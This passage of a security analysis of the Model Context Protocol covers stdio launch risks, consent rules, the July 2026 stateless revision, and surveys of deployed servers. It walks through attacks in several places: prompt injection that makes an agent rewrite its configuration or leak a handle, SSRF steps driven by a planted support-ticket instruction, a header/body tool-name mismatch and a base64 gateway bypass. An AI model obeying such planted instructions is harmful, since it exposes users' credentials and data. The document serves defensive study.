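The remaining proposal was a setting that developers would have to switch on before the SDK accepted a command from outside. The SDK receives the command as plain text, which doesn't show whether a programmer wrote it into the code or a stranger typed it into a form. The SDK would therefore have to either require the setting for every local server or rely on developers to declare where the text came from. Nearly every desktop host would switch the setting on, so it would not have made Windsurf safer.

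But this setting might well have stopped the attack on Letta, whose settings page didn't offer local servers. If Letta's developers had never meant to start local programs for users, they would have had no reason to turn the setting on. Reviewers could also search for it. It is the easiest of OX's proposals to implement, and in the replies that OX and flyingpenguin quote, nobody explains what was wrong with it.

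### Is MCP different from other program launchers?

Ben Hirschberg, technology chief of another security vendor, ARMO, argues in *If “stdio” is a Vulnerability, So Is “git clone”* (2026) that OX singled out MCP for something many developer tools do. Jupyter, a notebook program, has read commands from configuration files since about 2015. Visual Studio Code can run a command when someone opens a folder, and npm, which installs JavaScript packages, can run one during installation.

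He accepts that the downstream flaws are real, and uses Git, the version-control program, to explain the difference. Git is designed to run scripts called hooks from a particular folder. In 2024, researchers found that a malicious project could write its own script into that folder while a user was copying the project. The vulnerability was that the project could write to the folder, not that Git runs hooks. By the same reasoning, Windsurf is at fault for letting a web page change its configuration, and LangFlow for accepting commands from strangers.

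This is the better account of where the errors were, but it doesn't show that the SDK's design is good. A common design can still cause a great deal of harm. In late 2025, the Shai-Hulud worm used the installation feature of npm, Hirschberg's own example, to spread through more than 795 packages.

His comparison also works best for files on a developer's own machine. He ranks MCP's protection in the middle of the tools he examines, because Claude Desktop and Cursor require a restart and approval for each server. The web platforms in OX's first family did not give the machine's owner this protection.

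Hirschberg and OX agree more than their headlines suggest. He thinks the new danger comes from AI agents, because older tools rely on a person to review a configuration file before the computer acts on it, while an agent can write the file after reading a hostile web page. He recommends copying the approval method of direnv, a tool that loads settings for each project folder. Direnv stores a hash of the file the user approved and requires approval again after any edit. This resembles the pinning that Invariant Labs proposed for tool descriptions, and it could have stopped the Windsurf attack if the agent could not approve the change itself.

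Few of the experts who commented were independent. Kevin Curran, a professor of cybersecurity at Ulster University, told Infosecurity Magazine that the research exposed "a shocking gap" and that OX had done the right thing. Jake Moore of ESET, another security vendor, told ITPro that MCP's designers had put capability before control. Neither addressed the comparison with other launchers or assessed OX's particular fixes. Hirschberg, who makes the detailed technical case on the other side, works for a vendor, and Smimite's team publishes an MCP server.

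### The consent rules of November 2025

The specification project had published rules on local installation before OX contacted Anthropic. The rules began as SEP-1024, a proposal on client security, and appear on the *Security Best Practices* page that accompanies revision 2025-11-25. That page lists a malicious startup command in a client's configuration as the first of three attacks on local servers.

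The rules apply to clients with one-click setup, where a user clicks a link or button and the client fills in the configuration. Before connecting a new local server this way, the client MUST:

- show the exact command, including all its arguments, without cutting anything off;
- explain that this is a potentially dangerous operation that runs code on the user's system;
- obtain explicit approval and let the user cancel.

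These requirements are much firmer than the consent principles of November 2024. A tester can create an installation link with a very long command and check whether the dialog shows all of it. The ban on truncation also addresses the weakness that Invariant exploited in Cursor's approval dialogs in April 2025, but only for installation.

The user still has to understand the command she is shown, and a command that downloads and runs a package looks much the same whether the package is safe or malicious. The page also says that clients SHOULD highlight suspicious commands, warn that a server has the same privileges as the client, and run the server in a sandbox with access to only the files and network connections it needs. The sandbox would help even when the user approves a harmful server, but it takes the most work to implement, and developers may skip it.

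The binding rules offer little protection against OX's four families. Windsurf's agent changed the file itself, so a developer could argue that no one-click setup had taken place. A wider rule would have covered Windsurf by requiring the same dialog whenever a client is about to start a new or changed command, however the command got into the file. Even that rule would fail on the web platforms, because the person giving consent doesn't own the machine.

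The page's closest match to the web cases is a section on proxies, which are separate services that start local servers for a client. It warns that an attacker who gains control of the client's web interface could use the proxy to run any command, and it recommends sandboxes, logging and extra authorization for dangerous commands. But the section calls stdio "not inherently vulnerable" and limits the warning to attacks that start by compromising the client. An attacker on LangFlow didn't need to compromise anything first, because any visitor could use the settings.

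The July 2026 revision's main security change, the check on the authorization server's name, doesn't affect any of these attacks. They happen before the client and server exchange their first message, so rules about messages can't prevent them. Most of OX's proposals concern the SDKs, which the maintainers can change without waiting for a new revision. The Model Context Protocol page for the Security Interest Group lists isolation of stdio processes as a topic the group shares with the transports working group. Isolation would limit the damage in all four families of attack, including on the web platforms, where asking for consent doesn't help.

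## The July 2026 revision: stateless requests and the duties they move

Revision 2026-07-28 mostly changes the messages that clients and servers exchange. The largest change is that the maintainers removed sessions and the opening handshake, mainly to help large services grow. Servers no longer have to remember a client from one request to the next. The change also ended one known attack, but server developers now have to write several checks.

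### What a session was

In revision 2025-11-25, a client opened the connection with an `initialize` message that gave the client's name, its protocol version and the optional features it supported. If the server replied with a session ID, the client had to attach it to every later request. *Migrate Sessions to Stateless Requests with MCP 2026-07-28* (Vaswani, 2026) explains that this handshake was mandatory but the session ID was optional.

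A server could use the session to keep data between tool calls. If a user asked her assistant to put shoes and then socks in a shopping cart, each tool call included only the item, and the shop's server used the session ID to find the right cart.

But no revision defined when a session began or ended. *Sessionless MCP via Explicit State Handles* (Alexander, 2026), the proposal that removed sessions, reports that ChatGPT opened a new one for every tool call, while most desktop applications kept one from launch until exit. The cart would therefore be empty again in ChatGPT before the socks were added, while in a desktop application two separate conversations would share one cart. The Agentic AI Foundation points out that instructions from one conversation could then influence the other.

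A stolen session ID could also let an attacker into someone else's session. Suppose the shop requires a login and uses the project's Python SDK:

1. A customer logs in, and the server gives her client a session ID.
2. An attacker with his own account finds that ID, perhaps in a log file.
3. He sends a request with his own valid token and her session ID.
4. The SDK looks up the session by its ID alone, without checking who opened it. He can now see and change her cart.

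This is session hijacking. The OAuth checks don't stop the attacker because his token is genuine. Alexander cites the Python SDK as a real case of the flaw in the fourth step.

### Why the maintainers removed sessions

The Model Context Protocol release post calls the stateless design "one of the most highly-requested features" from developers who wanted better reliability and scalability. Any copy of a server can now answer any request, so operators no longer need to route each user to the same copy or maintain a shared store.

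Alexander also argues that removing sessions helps AI agents that start helper agents. A server could offer different tools in different sessions, so every helper had to fetch every server's tool list. With 20 helpers and 10 servers, that makes 200 requests. Without sessions, the main agent can fetch the 10 lists once and share them.

Security isn't among his reasons. He mentions the Python flaw only to argue that the replacement is no worse than what developers already had.

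To estimate how much the change would disrupt existing servers, he reports an automated survey of 1,000 randomly chosen open-source MCP servers. Ninety percent never referred to a session ID, and 2.5% used one to store application data. Another 0.5% tied login data to a session ID, so a careless migration of those servers could create a security flaw. A language model classified the servers, and the survey counted abandoned hobby projects the same as popular services, so it is weak evidence of how many users the change affected.

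### Handles that the model can see

A server that needs to keep data between requests now gives that data a name, called a handle. The shop's server offers a tool that creates a basket and returns a handle such as `bsk_a1b2c3`, and the model includes that string in each later call. Many servers already worked this way. GitHub's, for example, returns a number for each new pull request and requires that number in later calls.

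Unlike the session ID, which traveled in a header, a handle is part of the conversation, so it can end up in a chat log, in the instructions for a helper agent, or in text the user pastes to a colleague. An attacker who finds or guesses the handle can try to use the basket as his own. This attack, called state handle hijacking, works if the server doesn't check who is calling.

According to the Model Context Protocol's security page, servers that implement authorization MUST verify every request and MUST NOT treat possession of a handle as authentication. They SHOULD generate handles at random and SHOULD tie each to the user named in the verified token. A tester with two accounts can check this by creating a basket with one account and trying to open it from the other using its handle.

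A server without a login can't make that check, so anyone who has the handle can access the basket. Alexander recommends giving such handles a limited lifetime and at least 128 bits of randomness. An attacker trying a billion handles a second would need about 10²² years to try them all. If baskets were numbered in sequence instead, a customer with basket 1042 could guess that 1041 exists. Randomness doesn't protect a handle that has leaked.

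Clients also hold the `requestState` string from multi round-trip requests, which servers MUST protect against tampering whenever it affects access or what they do.

### Tool names in the headers

Companies often put a gateway in front of their servers to block certain requests. Until July, a gateway had to read the body of an MCP message to find out which tool the client was calling. The new revision requires clients to repeat the method and the tool's name in the HTTP headers, where a gateway can read them without parsing the body.

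If the gateway allows `search` and blocks `delete_file`, an attacker can exploit this by writing `search` in the header and `delete_file` in the body. The gateway reads the header and lets the request through, and the server reads the body and deletes the file. The attacker needs control of the client software. Misleading the model with a planted instruction isn't enough, because a correctly working client copies the name from the body into the header.

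Under Model Context Protocol's *Streamable HTTP* (2026), any server that processes the body MUST reject a request whose headers and body give different names. This rule is strong because it's easy to test and SDK developers can build it in. But it applies only to servers that use the new revision. An attacker could label a request with an older version, under which a server doesn't have to compare the names. Gateways that filter on these headers therefore SHOULD reject requests that give an older version or none. A company with older clients can't easily follow that advice, so its gateway still has to read the body.

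The encoding rules create another possible gap. Headers can't safely carry every character, so clients encode unusual names in base64. Gateways that inspect names MUST decode them first. If a gateway blocks the text `delete_file` without decoding names, an attacker could get past it by sending the name in base64. The server would decode the name, find that it matches the body, and run the tool. A gateway that permits only names on an approved list would be safer, since the encoded name wouldn't be on the list.

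Servers can also have clients copy a tool's arguments into headers. A database server might do this with the region, so that a gateway can route the query. If a developer marks an argument for copying and it contains a password or a customer's name, that value becomes visible to the proxies and logging systems along the way. The rules on the transport page restrict the argument's type and the header's name, but the developer has to judge whether the value is sensitive.

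### Private results in a shared cache

Servers must now state how long clients may reuse a tool list or a file's contents, and whether the copy is public or private. A gateway may serve a public copy to anyone. Under Model Context Protocol's *Caching* (2026), a cache MUST NOT share a private copy between callers with different access tokens.

A wrong label can expose private data. Suppose a personnel server marks everything public. A manager's assistant reads a salary file through the company's gateway, which keeps a copy. When an intern's assistant requests the same file, the gateway returns that copy.

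Servers MUST apply access controls and MUST NOT rely on the label alone. This rule limits the harm from a leaked tool list fairly well, because the intern may learn that a tool exists but still can't call it. It doesn't protect the salary file, because the gateway answers the intern without contacting the server. The label is effectively the access control for file contents, yet the instruction to set it correctly uses only a lowercase "should".

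The Python and PHP SDKs have a safer default than the caching proposal, which treated a missing label as public. According to Model Context Protocol's *Caching hints*, the Python SDK marks every result private and immediately out of date unless the developer chooses otherwise. The PHP SDK has the same default, and its reference, Model Context Protocol's *CachePolicy*, calls the choice of public "a disclosure decision only the operator can make". With either SDK, the leak therefore occurs only if a developer changes the default, whether deliberately or through a misunderstanding.

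Caching could also prolong tool poisoning. The caching page sets no upper limit on how long a copy may stay fresh. An attacker who briefly controls a server could publish a poisoned tool description, mark it public and give it a one-year lifetime. A shared gateway might then keep serving it after the operator has repaired the server, unless the gateway receives notice of the change or fetches the list again before the copy expires.

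### The objections from Akamai and VentureBeat

Akamai, which sells network security, published its objections in June 2026, before the revision was final. In *The New MCP Specification*, Zavodchik, Fogel and Meiri acknowledge that the revision ends session hijacking at the protocol level, but argue that security decisions the protocol used to enforce now fall increasingly to server developers and platform operators. Nik Kale, who builds agent systems that use MCP, made a similar argument in *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential*, published in VentureBeat on 7 September 2026. He wrote that the revision "shifts enforcement from the protocol to your endpoints and developers".

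Both overstate how much the protocol had enforced. The session ID was optional, and the Python SDK didn't check whose it was. The Agentic AI Foundation says that sessions were not the source of identity in every implementation, though some designs did rely on them. Those designs now have to establish the caller's identity and authority on every request.

But developers did lose the benefit of a shared fix. The maintainers could have fixed the Python flaw once, in the SDK, for every server that used it, but they can't do the same for handles because an SDK can't distinguish a handle from any other text in a tool call. Each server's developer has to write the check, and some will forget. Alexander suggests that a later proposal could let servers mark which values are handles, which he left out of his own to keep it small.

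Zavodchik and colleagues at Akamai object that the specification warns developers to verify state objects but gives no standard way to do it. The final text requires protection for any `requestState` that matters and names two suitable methods. It doesn't prescribe a format, but different companies' servers don't need a common one because the server that writes the string also reads it.

They also warn that a client could claim to be an administrator in `_meta`, the part of a request that now contains the client's name and protocol version. A server that believed this would be badly insecure, but nothing in the new revision tells servers to take permissions from `_meta`. Permissions should come from the access token. The client already reported its own name in the old handshake, so self-reported information isn't new.

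Two of the complaints have little to do with the removal of sessions. The first concerns MCP Apps, an optional extension that lets servers supply small web pages for the host to display. An attacker might store a script through a tool, and the script would run when another user opened the page. Hosts must isolate these pages, but the script could still show a fake login form. The second concerns the Tasks extension, which lets a server keep working on a long job after answering the request, so an attacker could start many resource-intensive jobs and disconnect. This objection is sound because a task is meant to outlive its request, whereas a server SHOULD stop working on an ordinary request when the client drops it. The server decides which calls become tasks, so its operator can limit them.

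Kale is most concerned about prompt injection. He argues that an instruction planted in a support ticket could make the model send a valid handle to an attacker who never touches the server. This is possible, since the model can read the handle and copy it into an outgoing message. But if the server ties handles to users, the attacker can't use it from their own account. Kale's headline is true of servers that don't do this or have no login. He recommends checking the handle on every request, which is essentially the advice on the maintainers' security page.

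That remedy has a weakness he doesn't discuss, which sessions also had. An attacker could plant an instruction for the user's own assistant to change the delivery address on her basket. The request would contain her token and her handle, so it would pass every check.

Authorization is still optional under the revision, so Akamai also overstates the change when it describes a forced move to strict OAuth 2.1. SC Media's *Model Context Protocol overhaul introduces new security challenges for developers* (2026) repeats the claim.

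### How long the old forms remain

The July revision also brought the project's first formal policy for retiring features. The *Feature Lifecycle and Deprecation Policy* classifies each feature as Active, Deprecated or Removed, and normally requires at least twelve months between deprecation and removal. API Evangelist (2026), a blog about programming interfaces, calls the policy "genuinely good". It gives developers time to plan, but it also means that a weak feature normally stays in the standard for at least a year after it is deprecated.

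| Older form | Status in July 2026 | Earliest removal | Security weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| HTTP with Server-Sent Events | Deprecated since March 2025 | Three months after the policy became final | Has none of the new header checks |
| Dynamic Client Registration | Newly deprecated | July 2027 | A client can register under any name |
| Sampling | Newly deprecated | July 2027 | A server can send prompts to the user's model |
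| Sessions | Removed without a deprecation period | Already removed | A stolen ID may open another user's session |

A feature only becomes eligible for removal on these dates, and the maintainers may keep it longer. Dynamic registration will therefore remain in the specification for at least 20 months after November 2025, when the maintainers began recommending its replacement. They can act faster in an emergency. According to Zuplo, a company that sells API gateways, a security exception shortens the wait to ninety days. No feature has yet gone through the full process.

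The revision removed sessions without a deprecation period. Alexander wanted a clean break because a period in which both designs were valid would have prevented clients from sharing tool lists. The maintainers were thus willing to break existing servers at once for efficiency, but they gave dynamic registration the usual year despite its weakness. The cases differ, since many authorization servers still offer no other way for an unknown client to register.

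Programs already in use can keep features that the specification has removed. A server that depends on sessions can stay on the November 2025 revision indefinitely, and a client that supports both revisions will use the older one with that server. On release day, Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) described support for the new revision in the company's products as still rolling out.

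This compatibility lets a malicious server choose which revision's rules apply. A client that supports both revisions may try the new one first and fall back to the old one if the reply looks like an old server's. A malicious server can imitate that reply and regain abilities that the July revision removed, such as sending the user a question when she hasn't asked for anything. The fallback is optional, so a client could refuse it, or at least refuse to use an older revision with a server that has already used the new one. The Model Context Protocol transport page recommends neither precaution.

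## How far deployed servers and clients follow the specification

Since October 2025, researchers have surveyed MCP servers by reading their code or documentation and by connecting to them over the internet. Most of the surveys cover how servers handle logins. Many servers that look insecure in these surveys comply with the specification, under which authorization is optional and local servers should take their keys from the environment.

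### Static keys in open-source servers

*State of MCP Server Security 2025* (Skverer, 15 October 2025) reported that 88% of servers need credentials, 53% rely on static keys or tokens, and only 8.5% use OAuth. Tal Skverer works for Astrix, which sells tools for managing such credentials. His team downloaded the README files (introductory documentation) of 5,205 GitHub repositories and used a language model to work out what each server required.

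About 30% of the downloaded repositories were not real MCP servers, which would leave roughly 3,600. The search also favored projects with many stars, so the sample isn't random. For 26.4% of servers, the model couldn't classify the credential described in the README, so the true shares for static keys and OAuth could both be much higher.

The survey seems mainly to describe how a server logs in to the service behind it, such as GitHub's API, rather than how clients log in to the server. Of the servers that use API keys, 79% read them from environment variables. The specification has recommended this for stdio servers since March 2025, so the survey found a weakness the maintainers had accepted more than a failure by developers to follow the specification.

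Developers also had little choice in some cases. Trail of Bits' *Insecure credential storage plagues MCP* (2025) points out that many services behind MCP servers don't support OAuth, so users have to hand over long-lived keys.

### Logins on live servers

Two studies from 2026 contacted servers directly. In *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (May 2026), Zhou, Zhang and colleagues took 28,715 candidates from two search engines for internet-connected machines and kept the 7,973 that answered an MCP handshake. In *Exposed by Design* (2026), Padilla ran four scans between 15 and 24 July, confirmed 640 servers and tested 414 of them.

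| Study | What it counted | OAuth | Static keys or tokens | No login |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skverer | Open-source projects, from their documentation | 8.5% | 53% | Not measured |
| Zhou and colleagues | 7,973 live servers | 30.45% | 29% | 40.55% |
| Padilla | 414 live servers | 8.2% | Not given separately | 106 of 464 servers in one scan |

Padilla found that 91.8% of the servers he tested lacked OAuth. But he excluded servers that answered his first request with an authentication error, as a server that follows the authorization page must. His sample was therefore least likely to include the best-protected servers.

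The 40.55% from Zhou and colleagues is better evidence, though an open server isn't necessarily a mistake. Stack Overflow's *Is that allowed?* gives the example of Context7's server, which only supplies documentation and doesn't need to identify its readers. Most of the open servers Zhou and colleagues sampled at random were tests or demonstrations, but one let anyone query more than 5,000 of a company's internal records, including customers' names, phone numbers and addresses. Its operator had broken the general rule that servers MUST implement access controls, but not the authorization page, which is optional.

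### Flaws in servers that use OAuth

Zhou and colleagues also tested the login process on 119 servers that use OAuth. They found 325 flaws in total, with at least one in every server. This result may not hold for all OAuth servers, because they tested only those that offer dynamic client registration and had to exclude 316 servers that they couldn't access because of strict company controls.

The most common finding, on 114 servers, was that an anonymous client could register any return address. The researchers count this as a flaw, and an attacker can exploit it. A server that accepts unknown clients can hardly have a list of their return addresses in advance, so this result mostly reflects the risk of dynamic registration, which the maintainers recommended until November 2025.

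Other findings are clearer failures by the servers. Eighty-one servers allowed logins without PKCE or with its weak "plain" method. On 28, the authorization server accepted a redirect URI that differed from the registered one, and 15 of those accepted a URI on an attacker's domain.

On one document-editing server, an attacker could create a login link with their own return address and no PKCE challenge, then send it to a user. If the user approved the login, the server would send the authorization code to the attacker, who could exchange it for an access token without a PKCE verifier.

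The March 2025 revision already required clients to use PKCE and told developers to validate redirect URIs. But an attacker who builds the login link will ignore a rule for clients, so the authorization server has to refuse any login without a PKCE challenge. Zhou and colleagues want the specification to make that refusal a MUST.

### Gaps in the official SDKs

Yang, Bai and Lu (2026), in *Compatibility at a Cost*, counted 275 clauses in the June 2025 revision. Only 59 were unconditional MUSTs, while 78 were MUSTs that apply in particular situations and 138 were weaker.

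The researchers then compared ten official SDKs with these clauses, using program analysis and a language model, and found 1,270 cases in which an SDK didn't implement a clause. About 14% of such findings were false alarms. Many of the clauses are optional, so an SDK can omit them and still comply. The method for identifying dangerous omissions marked 1,265 of the 1,270 as exploitable, so it filtered out almost none. The maintainers' response is stronger evidence, since they acknowledged 20 of the 26 reports that the researchers submitted and gave 5 high priority.

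The paper's main example is weak. The Python SDK didn't notify clients when a server's tools changed, and the researchers argue that a malicious server could use this to change a tool description without alerting clients. But its operator could suppress the notice with any SDK. The omission matters more for honest servers, whose clients may keep using an outdated list of tools.

In *MCPGuard*, a November 2026 preprint, Sun, Liu and colleagues made fewer claims and checked them more thoroughly. They confirmed 13 gaps in the Python SDK and 19 in the TypeScript SDK, mostly by sending the SDK invalid messages and checking whether it accepted them. For instance, the Python SDK accepted 1001 for a setting that must be between 0 and 1. The same SDK versions had passed all 42 applicable checks in the project's own conformance suite.

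The researchers also sent malformed web addresses, in two metadata fields, to 32 public servers whose operators had agreed to the test, and all 32 accepted them. A malformed address does no harm until a program opens or displays it, so most of these gaps are probably minor. But the result shows that servers inherit an SDK's omissions, and that an SDK can pass the conformance suite without enforcing the specification.

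### Servers that change under the same name

Kraishan (2026), in *Same Name, Different Server*, scanned the code of 14,353 of the 21,643 servers listed in an August 2026 copy of the official MCP registry. He then checked a sample of the scanner's findings by hand, which most such surveys don't do. Correcting for false alarms lowered the estimated share of servers with a serious weakness from 11.1% to about 7.6%.

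The scanner was particularly bad at detecting command injection, where only 7 of the 42 findings he checked were real. Oliveira and Fiser, of the security company Trend Micro, report a similar problem in *Hunt Them All*. They swept more than 19,000 repositories, and 4.1% of the vulnerabilities that AI identified were exploitable. Surveys that report raw scanner results may therefore overstate the number of exploitable vulnerabilities.

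Kraishan's registry data are also relevant to rug pulls. Of 8,900 servers with more than one published version, 40.6% had changed what they advertised without changing any identifier. That figure includes rewritten descriptions, most of which are presumably harmless. The 370 servers that moved their remote address to a different host under the same name are more worrying. Many may have just switched hosting companies, but a client that had already installed the server would receive no notice either way.

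None of the registry's 72,606 version records contains a tool description, so a user can't use the registry to check whether a tool's description has changed since she approved it. Her client may not detect a change either, because no revision of the specification requires clients to pin tool descriptions.

### Which revisions are in use

In January 2026, Stack Overflow called the June 2025 revision "more widely implemented" than the November 2025 revision. It gave no figures, but the claim is plausible because the November revision was only about two months old.

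Priyadarshini explains in *MCP is going stateless, and the upgrade breaks in both directions* that a client that supports only the July 2026 revision can't communicate with a server that supports only an older one, and a client that supports only an older revision can't communicate with a server that supports only the new one. A product therefore has to support both old and new revisions to work with everyone.

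Agentic AI Foundation's *The Ecosystem Responds to Stateless MCP* lists GitHub, Cloudflare, AWS and Supabase among the companies that announced support for stateless MCP within days of its release, and reports that the four main SDKs still work with older clients. GitHub stopped storing sessions and added a wrapper so that older clients could still log in. This is a promotional account of early adopters, and it offers little information about the thousands of small servers that were each written by one person who may no longer maintain them. On the client side, Anthropic had only begun to roll out support on release day, when its directory listed more than 950 servers.

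None of these sources reports how many clients or servers support each revision. The surveys of live servers don't cover the July revision, because Padilla finished his last scan four days before it came out. Later scans will need a different method, because Padilla and Zhou and colleagues both identified servers by their answer to the `initialize` message. The July revision removed that message, so their method would miss a server that supports only the new revision.

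### The login behind the server

Some rules are hard to follow even for willing developers. Suppose a company runs one MCP server through which its employees use Stripe, a payments service. Each employee's client has a token for the MCP server, but the server also needs a credential for Stripe. Under the ban on token passthrough, in force since June 2025, the server may not forward the employee's token, and the June revision offered no standard way to get one for Stripe.

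In *MCP's Identity Crisis* (November 2025), the blogger peteski22 argued that this drove developers to static keys, citing the official servers of Stripe, GitHub and the monitoring company Grafana. Each server took a single key at startup, so everyone who used the same copy acted under the same identity. A company that wanted to tell its employees apart had to run a copy for each of them.

The proposed remedy was to give each request an optional field holding a second token, issued for the service behind the server. The company's identity system would obtain this token, and the MCP server would check it and pass it on. The blogger argued that if we trust servers with users' data, we can also trust them with a short-lived token.

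A server normally receives only the data for a particular request, but a token lets the server, or anyone who breaks into it, fetch anything the token covers until it expires. A static key carries the same risk and usually lasts much longer, so the proposal would have been an improvement for a company that now uses static keys.

The blogger's account of how the problem arose is less convincing. According to Skverer, almost all the sample servers published at MCP's launch already used static credentials, seven months before the ban. The GitHub and Grafana examples also take their keys from the environment, as the specification recommends for local servers, though the post presents all three official servers as departing from the recommended practice.

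The November 2025 revision partly filled the gap with URL mode elicitation, in which the user logs in to the other service through a browser. The blogger had objected to the draft because a scheduled job has no browser, company networks often block outside login pages, and every server developer would need to write code to obtain, store and renew tokens.

Tests by Zhou and colleagues support the worry about the extra code. Of their 119 servers, 81 logged in to another service on the user's behalf, and 18 of those had a flaw in handling that login. Seven sent the client's return address through the user's browser in a string that was not protected against changes. An attacker could substitute his own address, send the altered link to a user, and receive her authorization code. These servers did not necessarily use URL mode, but URL mode requires much the same code.

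Stack Overflow recommends token exchange, an existing OAuth method. The MCP server presents the employee's token to an authorization server and receives a new token for the service it needs to call. The new token can identify both the client and the MCP server. This method complies with the ban on forwarding the original token and needs no browser. It works well for a company's own systems, but it won't work with Stripe unless Stripe trusts the company's authorization server.

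Enterprise-managed authorization, stable since June 2026, removes the browser from the client's login to the MCP server, and a draft extension would let unattended programs log in with their own credentials. Neither covers the server's login to Stripe. This is less of a problem when a service runs its own MCP server, because one company controls both sides. A company that wants to put its own server in front of someone else's API still has much the same problem that peteski22 described.

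### Request forgery at Google, JPMorgan and elsewhere

*Google, JPMorgan and two governments fixed the same MCP flaw* (Stanciuc, 6 October 2026) reported that five organizations had fixed the same kind of weakness in their MCP servers. They were Google, JPMorgan, Weaviate (which makes a database for AI applications), France's digital directorate DINUM, and the Indonesian city of Tangerang. Syed Anas Mohiuddin, an independent researcher, had reported all five weaknesses.

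The weakness is server-side request forgery (SSRF), in which an attacker gets a server to send a request to an address he has chosen. Suppose a company's MCP server has a tool that fetches documentation pages:

1. The attacker plants an instruction in a support ticket, telling the model to read a page at a certain address. The address belongs to an internal service that gives the company's cloud machines their credentials.
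2. The model reads the ticket and calls the tool with that address.
3. The server runs inside the company's network, so it can reach the internal service, which the attacker can't. It fetches the credentials and returns them as if they were documentation.
4. Another planted instruction has the model send the result to the attacker. If the server has no login, he can skip the ticket, call the tool himself and read the answer directly.

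To avoid being sent to an internal address, the server has to check the IP address it is about to connect to, and repeat the check after every redirect. Checking only the text of the address isn't enough, because a harmless-looking site can redirect the server to an internal address, and an attacker can change where a domain name points between the check and the request.

Google's MCP Toolbox for Databases did neither. Its public advisory, which credits Mohiuddin, rates the flaw 8.0 out of 10 and lists versions 0.3.0 to 1.4.0 as affected. The fix adds lists of allowed and blocked addresses and a guard against changes to the domain's records. Stanciuc's claims about JPMorgan and Weaviate, by contrast, rest on his own account. He also says that five US federal MCP servers, including one for veterans' claims, have unresolved findings.

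It is hard to say how common the flaw is. Padilla's tests flagged 29 of 414 servers, but one of his two criteria was a response at least five seconds slower than usual, which can have other causes.

Mohiuddin had predicted in May that teams with no shared code would keep making this mistake, and he takes the five cases as proof that the problem is structural. They are weaker evidence than that, because request forgery is an old flaw in all kinds of web software and five cases don't show that it is more common in MCP servers. However, MCP does change who chooses the address. A developer may think of the caller as a trusted colleague when it is a model that has just read a ticket written by a stranger.

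#### Could the specification have prevented it?

The security page warns about request forgery and advises blocking private network addresses, but only in the context of clients that fetch login metadata. For a server's own tools, the closest binding rule is that servers MUST validate tool inputs. That rule dates from November 2024 and doesn't mention web addresses.

*Security Considerations for Model Context Protocol (MCP) Implementations in AI Agent Systems* (Syed, 2026), an Internet-Draft from June 2026, goes further and claims that the specification "does not define normative security requirements". This is wrong, because the rule on inputs is such a requirement. The draft proposes its own security guidance, but anyone can submit an Internet-Draft, and this one has no official standing.

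The maintainers could write a more specific rule requiring a server that fetches an address from a tool call to check where the address leads, before the first request and after each redirect. A tester could give the server an address that redirects to a machine on the server's own network. Some servers exist to search a company's internal pages, so the rule couldn't ban private addresses altogether. Operators would need to list the addresses they allow.

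But the JPMorgan case suggests that a rule alone would not have been enough. According to Mohiuddin, the server had two tools that fetched pages. One checked the domain against an approved list, and the other fetched any address it received. The developers evidently knew about the danger but missed it in one of the two tools. An SDK function that fetches web pages with these checks built in would probably have helped them more than another MUST requirement in the specification.
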